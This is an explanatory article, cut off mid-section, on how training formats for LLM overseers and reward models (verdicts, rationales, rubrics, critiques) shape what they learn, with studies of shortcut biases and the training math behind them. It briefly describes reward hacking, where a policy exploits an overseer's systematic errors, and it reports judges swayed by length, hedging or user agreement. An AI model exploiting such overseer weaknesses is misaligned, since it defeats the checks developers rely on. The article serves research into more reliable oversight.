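# How the format of supervision shapes what an overseer model learns to do

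## Overseer models and the four ways to supervise them

An overseer model is a machine-learning system, now almost always a large language model, that developers train to assess the outputs of other AI systems. It takes in an answer, a summary or a piece of code and returns a verdict, which can be a preferred answer, a score or a class. Judge, evaluator, verifier and reward model are rough synonyms. The format of supervision is how developers show an overseer what a good judgment looks like during training. They may give it only the right verdict, or add written reasons, a list of criteria, or a free-form account of what is wrong with an output.

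People train overseers because they can't do all the judging themselves. In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a model of their preferences judged the rest. Saving human effort is still a reason to train overseers, but there are now others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than anyone can review its work, or in a field the reviewer doesn't know. In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue that human judgment is a poor standard on hard material. People checking a proof or a program under time pressure make mistakes, and may favour the answer that is longer or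 sounds more plausible.

Developers use overseers to rank finished models, filter training data and pick the best of several candidate answers. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where an overseer's scores train another model, called the policy. This last use is the most demanding. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) explains that a scoring error in a one-off evaluation only adds noise, but a systematic error in reinforcement learning rewards the policy for exploiting it. This exploitation is usually called reward hacking.

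### Numbers or text, one answer or two

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, with no explanation. Developers build one by attaching a small layer, the value head, to a pretrained language model. The value head converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the training data alone determine the criteria behind that score. A generative reward model writes text, usually a rationale, and a program then extracts the verdict or score from that text.

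Generative models use far more compute per judgment than scalar models, which matters when a training run needs a very large number of judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at more than a hundredfold. It estimates that a scalar model uses about as much compute per judgment as a language model uses to generate one token (a word or a piece of a word), while a generative model may write hundreds of tokens.

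Overseers also differ in how many answers they see at once. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of generative judge. The pairwise judge reads a question with two answers and names the better one, while the pointwise judge reads the question with one answer and scores it. Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, meaning that their verdict may flip when the answers swap places. A pointwise judge can't have this problem because it sees only one answer at a time. It can still learn from pairwise labels. *J1* had it score both answers separately and rewarded it when the preferred one scored higher. The choice between pairwise and pointwise is independent of the choice between numbers and text. For example, some scalar models are pairwise.

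### One judgment in four formats

Suppose a city's engineers report that they found corrosion in two cables of a road bridge on 3 May, that the city closed the bridge to lorries on 9 May, and that repairs will take six weeks. An AI system writes two summaries of the report.

> Summary A: Inspectors found corrosion in two cables on 3 May. The city closed the bridge to lorries on 9 May.
>
> Summary B: Inspectors found corrosion in two of the bridge's cables on 3 May. The city closed the bridge to lorries on 19 May, and repairs will take six weeks.

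B is fuller and reads a little better than A, but it gives the wrong date for the closure, so a careful reader prefers A. What does the training record for this preference contain?

As a bare verdict, it is one line.

> Better summary: A

This record doesn't show whether A won because of its date, because it is shorter or because it came first. Some data sets also grade the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had annotators use a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), on which A's win might be a −2. This score is more informative than a letter, but it still doesn't explain why the annotator preferred A.

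The second format adds a rationale, a written argument for the verdict.

> Rationale: Summary A has the closure on 9 May, as in the report. Summary B has it on 19 May, and a wrong date matters more than a missing repair time.
>
> Better summary: A

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores judgments in this format, with one field for the rationale and one for the better answer. The rationale may come from a person, a stronger model, or the overseer itself. Developers can compare an overseer's own rationale with a reference rationale, which comes from a person or a stronger model.

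In the third format the record contains a rubric, an explicit list of criteria, with a score for each item.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date matches the report | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| The cause of the closure appears | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| The length of the repairs appears | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The rubrics of Yu and colleagues also give each criterion a description, a weight and a score, and the overall reward adds up the scores. They mark each criterion as essential or additional, so that doing well on minor points can't make up for a serious failure. If accurate dates are essential, B's total drops from 0.4 to zero. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with comparisons, so the judge decides whether A or B is better on each criterion, or neither. In the bridge example, A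 would win one criterion, tie on another and lose the third, and the overall result would depend on how much weight the judge gives to dates.

The last format is a free-form critique, which points out faults and need not pick a winner.

> Summary B misdates the closure: it was 9 May, not 19 May. Summary A omits the six weeks of repairs.

A writer could use this to fix both summaries, which is harder to do with the other three records. A critique also works when there is only one output. Unlike a rationale, which supports a verdict and may leave out the faults of the favoured side, a critique lists faults wherever they are. Papers use these words loosely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "critique" for the text that a judge writes on its way to choosing an answer, which is a rationale by the definitions above.

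### What the overseer reads, what it writes, and what gets graded

The phrase "a rubric-based judge" could describe at least three different systems. The judge may apply a rubric it is given, write its own rubric before deciding, or write its own rubric and have developers check the rubric's quality. The term "rationale" is similarly ambiguous, and much confusion about overseers comes from failing to distinguish what a model reads, what it writes, and which part of its writing is graded.

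Wang and colleagues at Alibaba make the separation with a line of probability theory. Write x for the question, A and B for the answers, c for the judge's written reasons and v for its verdict. The probability that a judge produces a particular combination of reasons and verdict splits into two factors:

P(c, v | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) · P(v | x, A, B, c)

The first factor covers the reasons, and the second covers the verdict given those reasons. Verdict-only supervision has a right answer for v but none for c. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges equally likely to reach the correct verdict therefore earn the same average reward, however much their rationales differ. In the bridge example, "A, because its date is right" and "A, because it is shorter" both earn full reward.

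So a model may write at length even when its reward depends only on its verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues built one variant that writes out its thinking, then a score for each answer, then a verdict, and only the verdict affects the reward. Yu and colleagues have their reward model fill in a form with a field for reasoning and a set of fields for each criterion. They grade the fields that a program can check but not the reasoning.

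| Overseer | Reads | Writes | Graded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar reward model | Question, one answer | A number | Whether the preferred answer gets the higher number |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, variant with scores and verdict | Question, two answers | Reasoning, two scores, a verdict | The verdict |
| Yu and colleagues | Question, one answer, a finished rubric | Reasoning, a result for each criterion | The results, without the reasoning |
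| Chen and colleagues | Question, two answers | Its own rubric, a verdict on each criterion, a final preference | All three |

The last row reflects Chen and colleagues' argument that judging involves three decisions: which criteria matter, how the answers compare on each, and how to combine those comparisons into a preference. A label for the final preference supervises only the third decision.

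### The training methods

Scalar reward models usually learn from preference pairs by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Let r(x, y) be the score that the model gives to answer y to question x. The model's probability that A beats B is

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the people who labelled the pair preferred A, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

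L = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Suppose the model scores bridge summary A at 1.0 and summary B at 0.2. The difference is 0.8, the probability for A is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push A's score up and B's down. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and a Bradley-Terry score has no meaning by itself.

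Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a generative overseer. Developers give the model a finished judgment and adjust it to make each successive token of that judgment more probable. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the judgments. Every token normally carries the same weight, so if a judgment has a thirty-word rationale and a one-letter verdict, most of the training goes into the wording of the rationale. Ye and colleagues warn that a model can learn the phrasing shared by judgments that favor the first answer and judgments that favor the second, without learning which judgment is right for a given input.

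Preference optimisation addresses this by training the model on comparisons between judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, known as DPO, as a way to train language models on preferences with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. For an overseer, each training pair consists of a better and a worse judgment of the same case. Training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. Ye and colleagues sampled several judgments of each case from the model itself and paired those that had the right verdict with those that didn't. Because the samples sometimes all favoured one side, they also prompted the model with a hint towards the right verdict, then with one towards the wrong verdict, and had it argue for each. Sun and colleagues add pairs in which both judgments reach the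 correct verdict and only the quality of the reasons differs. The loss is the same for both kinds of pair, so what the model learns depends on how the pairs are chosen.

In reinforcement learning, the overseer writes its own judgments and receives a reward for each. Whitehouse and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In a stricter version, they give the reward only if the verdict is right whichever answer comes first. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several judgments of the same case and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight judgments are right, the average is 0.75. After division by the standard deviation, each correct judgment gets a training signal of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing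 from the case, so Chen and colleagues kept only cases that their starting model got right between two and six times out of eight.

GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same training signal, including the tokens of the rationale. Verdict-only reinforcement learning therefore changes the reasons an overseer writes, even though nobody has graded them. It makes reasoning that tends to precede a correct verdict more likely, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

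### The recurring test sets

Four collections of test cases come up again and again in research on overseers.

- HelpSteer3, from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, has over 40,000 human comparisons of AI responses in general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks, each with short written justifications.
- RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built to catch judges that go by style, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and presents both in plainer and more elaborate versions.
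- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, one objectively correct and one not, and the judge sees every pair in both orders.
- RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe, covers six domains and mostly asks for the one good answer among four, so that guessing yields 25%.

All but HelpSteer3 record only which answers are good, so by themselves they can be used to score an overseer's verdicts but not its reasons. This is a limitation because the choice of format raises one question about verdicts and another about reasons. The first is whether an overseer trained on bare labels learns shortcuts, superficial cues such as length that happen to predict the labels. The second is whether an overseer trained on written rationales judges more faithfully, so that its stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict,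 or only writes more persuasive rationales.

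## What a bare verdict teaches

Most scalar reward models, and some judges that generate text, learn only from verdicts. Such a model has to learn how to judge from thousands of examples of which answer won. The concern is that it will learn a superficial method. Part of this concern is logical and applies to any model. The rest is empirical, and the evidence is mixed.

### Why labels leave the rule open

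A pairwise label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. The loss depends only on how the overseer's predictions compare with these labels. If two rules, "prefer the answer with the correct facts" and "prefer the shorter answer", pick the same winner with the same confidence in every training pair, their losses are equal and the labels give no reason to favor either one. Which rule the overseer learns then depends on other things, such as what the model learned in pretraining and which cues it can compute easily. The difference shows only on new cases where the rules disagree.

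This argument shows that labels can fail to rule out a shortcut, but not that a model will learn one. It also applies to written reasons, because a finite set of rationales still fits more than one rule, though fewer than labels alone do. In the bridge example, a rationale that points to 9 May rules out a mere preference for shorter answers.

Suppose an overseer is trained on 100 pairs of answers, all correctly labeled. The better answer is the longer one in 90 pairs and the shorter one in the other 10. An overseer that always picks the longer answer scores 90% without reading either answer. On new data where length and quality are unrelated, the same overseer scores 50%, no better than chance.

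A rule that tracks quality scores 100% on the same training pairs. The loss does favour it, and one might expect training to find it in the end. But the pull towards quality weakens once the model has learned about length. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pushes on the model in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. At the start that probability is 0.5 for every pair, so a feature that tracks quality gets a total push of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The best that a pure length rule can do is to give the longer answer a probability of 0.9. From then on each of the 90 ordinary pairs pushes with a force of 0.1 and each of the 10 exceptions with 0.9, and the total push towards quality is

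90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18.

Nearly two thirds of the signal has gone, and half of what remains comes from ten pairs.

Human labels can make this worse. Suppose the annotators get the 90 ordinary pairs right but mistakenly pick the longer answer in five of the ten exceptions. The length rule and the quality rule now each predict 95 of the 100 labels. If the annotators get six exceptions wrong, the length rule fits the labels better than the quality rule does (96 against 94). Improving the training method can't fix this, because the labels themselves favor the length rule.

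### Shortcuts in scalar reward models

Real preference data are skewed towards longer answers, as shown by the older evidence gathered in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators choose. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. The once-common summary that reward models give long answers higher scores is now too simple.

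*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models, four of them recent and strong and one older model based on DeBERTa. It measured length bias on school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one, and then with the padded one. A model that judged only by correctness would do equally well in both comparisons.

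None of the five did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution once that solution was padded, so it was evidently responding to the padding. Several of the newer models often preferred a concise wrong solution to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

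The same models responded to other cues:

- **Position.** Moving the correct option around within a multiple-choice question changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. This is a matter of where an option stands in the text, so it can affect a model that scores one answer at a time.
- **Hedging.** Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.
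- **Agreement.** The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

The clearest numbers on formatting come from chat. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started from about 140,000 human votes between chatbot answers and kept pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer and that answer was no more heavily formatted than its rival. Five scalar reward models agreed with the person in 20% to 51% of these pairs, averaging 33%. These figures call for caution because *BiasReducer* selected the pairs by how people voted. Votes are noisy, and even a perfect model of the average voter would do badly on a set made up of votes against the usual pattern. The hard portion of RM-Bench avoids this problem because correctness determines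 its labels, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The five models averaged 52.5% on it, barely better than guessing.

One result from Liu and colleagues bears on underdetermination. They edited only the value head of each reward model, leaving its internal representations unchanged, to make it depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. Agreement on the chat pairs rose by 18 points on average, and in one model from 20% to 56%. The models evidently represented enough about the answers to rank them better than they did, but training on labels had left them relying on cues they didn't need. Some biases are harder to remove. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, hedging and position by removing a single direction from the representation, but when they tried this for agreement with the user, the models also agreed less often with users who were right.

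A model also may not have a single length bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding in mathematics, still gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Some of those higher scores may be deserved, since longer answers to general questions are often more complete. If so, a single correction for length would be wrong for some tasks.

Both studies show that reward models trained on preferences rely on shortcuts. Neither trained a second set of models on the same pairs with reasons added, so they don't show how much of this reliance comes from the bare-verdict format and how much from the choice of pairs or the annotators.

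### A case where verdicts improved the evidence too

The best evidence on the other side comes from contract review. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses ContractNLI, a data set that pairs each contract with the same 17 statements. The overseer decides whether the contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each statement. Human annotators had also marked the passages that justify each verdict. The researchers hid these annotations until the final evaluation, which let them check whether a model trained on verdicts alone would cite the right evidence.

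The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in two ways. For the label-only version, the training targets were bare verdicts and the prompt didn't mention evidence. For the other version, the same model and a larger one wrote candidate rationales with quotations. They discarded every candidate whose verdict didn't match the record, and for each case kept the one whose quotations best matched the contract's text. At test time, they asked both versions for a verdict and supporting quotations.

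| System | Verdict accuracy | Agreement with human evidence (F1) | Cases with every quotation verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest verdict | 0.463 | | |
| Lookup by statement, contract unread | 0.659 | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Trained on bare verdicts | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| Trained on filtered rationales | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 0.808 | 0.493 | 48.7% |

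F1 combines the proportion of cited passages that the annotators had marked with the proportion of marked passages that the model cited. Both methods improved it by a similar amount, and the 0.009 difference between them is well within the margin of error.

The lookup control is the most relevant to the question of shortcuts. It predicts the verdict from the identity of the statement, without reading the contract, and scores 0.659. The data set therefore contains a shortcut, since a model trained only on verdicts might learn the base rates for each statement instead of how to read the contract. The label-only model scored 24 points higher than the control. It may still use the base rates in some cases, but they can't account for most of what it does. When Nayakanti and colleagues corrected the untrained model's verdicts for the base rates of each statement, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points.

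The label-only model's quotations improved even though it never saw one in training. The researchers propose that this happened because its verdicts improved. Qwen3.5-9B could already find relevant passages, and a model that answers "not mentioned" quotes nothing, so correcting such an error adds a quotation. Their counts only partly fit this explanation. On the cases with human-marked evidence, the model offered a quotation slightly less often than before training (93.4% against 96.5%), yet the number of marked passages it found rose from 844 to 998. That is about 0.90 passages per case with a quotation, up from 0.74, so the model must also have chosen better passages. Reaching the right verdict may help a model pick the right passage, but the study didn't test this.

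The accuracy gap between the two methods should also be discounted somewhat. The filter left out the hardest 253 cases because no candidate rationale had reached the recorded verdict, so only the label-only model trained on them. About 1.4 of the 9.9 points come from output by the rationale-trained model that the scoring program couldn't read. Qwen wrote four fifths of the rationales itself, so the comparison is weak evidence about training on reasons written by experts.

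The study covers one corpus and one student model, with one training run per method, and its error margins account for variation in test cases but not between training runs. ContractNLI, including the hidden passages, has been public since 2021, so Qwen may have seen it in pretraining. The result still refutes the strong claim that bare labels teach only shortcuts. But it doesn't justify inferring evidence quality from accuracy, since GPT-5.2 gave more accurate verdicts than the untrained Qwen model without giving better evidence.

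### How many examples each kind of supervision needs

Learning theorists have asked a cleaner version of the question: how many fewer examples does a learner need if it sees the steps that lead to an answer? Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, imagine an expert that applies one fixed rule T times, producing one token each time, and whose last token is the answer. The learner sees either only the answers or the whole chain. In both cases the test counts only the answer. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, which is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and let ε be the error rate that the learner should reach. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of examples that suffices is

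- T · d / ε with answers only,
- d · log T / ε with the whole chain.

For d = 10 and T = 100, that is a ratio of about twenty to one. The factor T is unavoidable for some classes of rules, because any learner that sees fewer than d · T / 2 answers will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time on some target rule.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) sharpens both results. When the learner sees the chain, the number of examples it needs needn't grow with T. When it sees only the answers, that number can grow at almost any rate from zero to linear, depending on the class of rules. Hiding the steps can therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed, but for some problems it makes no difference.

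Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of a chain of thought by how quickly it exposes a wrong rule. Two rules may give the same answer in most cases but reach it by different steps. In the length example, the length rule and the quality rule agree on 90% of verdicts, so each new verdict has a one in ten chance of exposing the length rule. It takes 44 verdicts to be 99% sure of exposing it, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. If the learner also sees reasons, and the two rules agree on both verdict and reason in only 10% of cases, two examples are enough, because 0.1² = 0.01. In general, each example contributes −ln p towards exposing a wrong rule, where p is the share of cases in which that rule matches the right one on everything the learner can see. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to −ln p for the wrong rule that is hardest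 to expose.

In simulations with small abstract machines that read strings of ten symbols, showing the machine's internal states cut the number of examples needed by a factor of several hundred, close to the 600 that the theory predicted. For a simpler family of rules, it cut the number by a factor of about five.

All of these results assume that the right rule is among those the learner considers, and that the chain is the one that produced the answer. Joshi and colleagues also assume that the same rule operates at every step. Their guarantee shows no advantage for the chain when the number of possible rules is finite, though finding a rule that fits may still take far less computation with the chain. For overseers, the assumption about the chain is the doubtful one, because a person who prefers an answer and then writes down why may not report what moved them. Altabaa and colleagues show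 that if the learner can fit the answers but not the chains, selecting rules by how well they fit the chains can leave it with no guarantee, in which case it would do better to discard the chains.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, but about a different problem. Their steps belong to the work under review and not to the reviewer's reasoning. An agent takes H steps, each with its own hidden reward, and an overseer learns from the total alone. Jia and colleagues prove that it can predict the total reward of another agent with an error of order

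H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C is the coverage coefficient. It is the largest factor by which the new agent favours any combination of situation and action, compared with the agent that generated the data. Up to powers of H, labels on every step would do no better.

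A good step and a bad one can cancel out in a single total, but totals can still reveal how steps compare if the steps appear in different combinations. Suppose the first step is a or a′, the second is b or b′, and the data show that a + b = 2, a′ + b = 1 and a + b′ = 1. Subtracting the second total from the first gives a − a′ = 1, and subtracting the third from the first gives b − b′ = 1. It follows that a′ + b′ = 0, although that combination never occurred in the data.

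The result is also hard to apply to language models. It requires that the true reward be among the candidates and that different histories can lead to the same situation, with what happens next depending only on that situation. When a model writes text token by token, the situation is the whole text so far, so different histories never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of entire texts, which can be exponentially harder. Their theorem also concerns a fixed dataset. For a learner that has to explore, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps.

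An older experiment did find a gap in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems, using a large step-checking model in place of a human labeller. Models trained on labels for each step did better than models trained on labels for the whole solution at every size of data set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from a check of the final answer, which passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Jia and colleagues would attribute such gaps to the training algorithms rather than to a lack of information in the labels, but given what they say about coverage, that remains a conjecture for text.

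### When bare labels teach shortcuts

The first condition is that some cue, such as length, predicts the labels and the data contain few cases where the cue and quality favour different answers. The number of these exceptions matters more than the size of the data set. This is the coverage requirement again, since an overseer can only learn to separate length from quality if its training data include cases where they differ. Adding exceptions is therefore a remedy that needs no written reasons, but the newer reward models in the mathematics test show that it can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias tends to redirect optimisation towards others.

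The cue must also be easier for the model than the task. Qwen3.5-9B could read a contract and quote from it before training on verdicts, so the labels probably only had to bring out an existing skill. The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it relied on length. If this is the right reading, bare labels become safer as base models improve, except on work at the edge of what the model can judge, which is unfortunately where people most want an overseer.

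If the labels themselves already contain the shortcut, more data of the same kind won't help. Asking annotators for reasons may not help either, because an annotator who was swayed by length can sincerely write that the longer answer was more thorough. Having the overseer write reasons doesn't help by itself if its reward still depends only on the verdict. Researchers can plant a cue themselves to test directly whether training on explanations weakens its influence.

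Developers can easily miss all of this because they usually test an overseer on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, where the length rule also scores 90%.

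## Teaching an overseer by written rationales

Since several rules can fit the same labels, an obvious remedy is to give the overseer a reason with every verdict and train it to write both. Most preference data sets don't contain reasons, so either people are paid to write them or a language model generates them.

When a model writes the rationales, developers usually sample several for each case and keep those that end in the recorded verdict. This filter goes back to *STaR* (2022), a method for training a language model on its own worked answers. *STaR* explicitly assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. For problems the model kept getting wrong, *STaR* showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Most of the problems with rationale data come from filtering rationales by their verdict and from showing the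 model the answer before it writes them.

### From a written reason to a score

The overseer reads a question x and an answer y, and learns to write a rationale c, made up of tokens c₁ to cₙ, followed by a verdict v. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) − log p(v | x, y, c).

The training loss covers only the text that the overseer has to write, and the question and answer are context. If the writer of the rationale saw anything extra, such as a worked solution, developers leave it out of the overseer's input, because the overseer won't have it after training.

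A trained overseer then produces text, but ranking twenty answers takes a number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, end every rationale with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. That probability depends on the rationale before it, and a second sample may miss an error that the first one caught. They therefore sample K rationales, usually 32, and average:

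score = (1/K) · Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, cᵢ).

Suppose three of four rationales identify a mistake and each leads to a probability of 0.02 for "Yes", while the fourth misses it and leads to 0.94. The average is 0.25. In one of the paper's test cases, the reasoning verifier gave almost exactly this score to a solution that divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units. A conventional verifier gave the same wrong solution 0.84.

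### The generative verifier

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training Gemma, a family of small open models from Google, to check solutions to mathematics problems. The discriminative verifier outputs a number, like a scalar reward model. The direct generative verifier answers only "Yes" or "No". The third writes a rationale before answering. For school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales in its training data.

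Each verifier had trained only on school mathematics and had to pick the best of several candidate solutions. When the reasoning verifier chose, the share of school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, and the share of harder competition problems solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. These gains are measured against Gemini working without a verifier, so they are weak evidence about the effect of rationales. The comparison with the discriminative verifier is more useful, and the results there are much closer.

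| Test subject | No verifier | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The reasoning verifier's advantage over the discriminative verifier grows as the test problems become less like the training problems. On the competition problems, the reasoning verifier needed about five candidates to match the discriminative verifier's performance with 32.

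The direct verifier did about as well as the discriminative one or slightly better, so replacing a number with a word helps little by itself. The gain comes with written reasoning, but the reasoning verifier both learned from rationales and could reason at test time, so it is hard to tell which of these produced the gain. Averaging over rationales doesn't explain all of it, since a single rationale was enough to beat the discriminative verifier on college mathematics.

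Verifiers trained on better rationales performed better. For two toy tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, a program could write flawless rationales, and the reasoning verifier was nearly perfect on lists longer than any in training. Gemini's rationales for school mathematics were less reliable. Training on several rationales for each solution helped, perhaps because an error in one matters less when there are others.

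### Bootstrapping from the model itself

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write its own rationales while judging pairs of answers. They trained one version to imitate only the rationales that reached the recorded verdict. They trained a second with DPO to favour rationales with right verdicts over those with wrong ones. For a third, they gave the model writing the rationales the label and told it to explain why the winning answer was better. Training ran for three rounds, each on a fresh third of the data.

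The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, or from UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The test pairs came either from the same source or from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. These are the accuracies after the last round, by majority vote over 32 samples:

| Training on | UltraFeedback: same source | UltraFeedback: RewardBench | UltraInteract: same source | UltraInteract: RewardBench |
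|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rationales with right verdicts | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Right verdicts against wrong ones (DPO) | 73.6% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Rationales written with the label in view | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

Writing reasons gave no advantage on data similar to the training data. A Bradley-Terry model and a generative judge that writes no reasons both scored about 73% to 74% on UltraFeedback and about 94% on UltraInteract. But after training on UltraInteract, the DPO-trained judge that writes reasons scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the judge without reasons scored 70.8% and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance.

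That pattern is consistent with label-trained models having learned cues specific to their training source. But Llama already scored 76.6% on those questions before any training, so part of the DPO version's lead reflects ability that the label-trained models lost. On UltraFeedback, imitating filtered rationales alone did not improve on the untrained model's 67.8%. The improvement there came from contrasting those rationales with ones that reached the wrong verdict.

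Having a stronger model, GPT-4, write all the rationales didn't help either. The student fell to 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below where it had started. Mahan and colleagues suspect this happened because the student learns to continue from GPT-4's sentences but has to continue from its own at test time. In a run that began with GPT-4's rationales, two further rounds on the student's own reversed the drop. But this mismatch doesn't explain why a run that began with rationales from a larger Llama started well and then fell to 63.4% on RewardBench once the student switched to its own.

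### A million rationales from forty thousand

Human-written rationales are scarce, but a model can learn to write more. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, Qwen3-14B, to explain a given preference, using about 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples with the annotators' written feedback. This "preference-proving model" then wrote rationales for a million preference pairs that had labels but no reasons, and the overseer learned from the result.

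The overseer then went through three rounds of self-training on unlabelled pairs. In each round, it picked a winner in each pair, the preference-proving model wrote a rationale for that choice, and the overseer trained on both. A confidence threshold removed the less confident choices, leaving half a million pairs per round. The threshold can't remove confident mistakes, and the preference-proving model will write rationales for those too.

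With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, the finished overseer scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. The same base scored 79.2% when trained on the million labels without rationales, and a discriminative model scored 76.0%. Neither of those used unlabelled data, so the fairer comparison is with a variant that went through self-training but never wrote rationales, which scored 80.4%. Rationales added about five points, although here too the variant without them lost both the training text and the chance to think in writing.

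Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, gained less from rationales with a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, which had already been trained to reason at length. It scored 90.4% on RewardBench before further training and 92.0% after reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. The resulting model then wrote rationales, and the original QwQ-32B reached 92.1% after training on a selection of them. For a model that can already reason, learning from verdicts may therefore work about as well as learning from rationales. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a generative verifier without rationales and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward.

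### Reasons written to order

In the example of the two summaries of the bridge report, a writer told that A won will probably mention the wrong date in B. If the label is wrong and the writer is told that B won, it can explain just as fluently that B is fuller and includes the length of the repairs. The rationale is written to fit the label, so it can't correct a bad one, and it may not describe how a judge could have found the answer.

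*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured how readily models do this. The researchers gave a teacher model a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the right one and let it reason. It reached the planted answer in 59.1% of cases, about 46 percentage points above chance.

The best evidence that such reasoning makes poor training data comes from problem solvers rather than overseers. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems. In one condition, the model received only the problem. In the other, it also received the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and trained the same model on each set.

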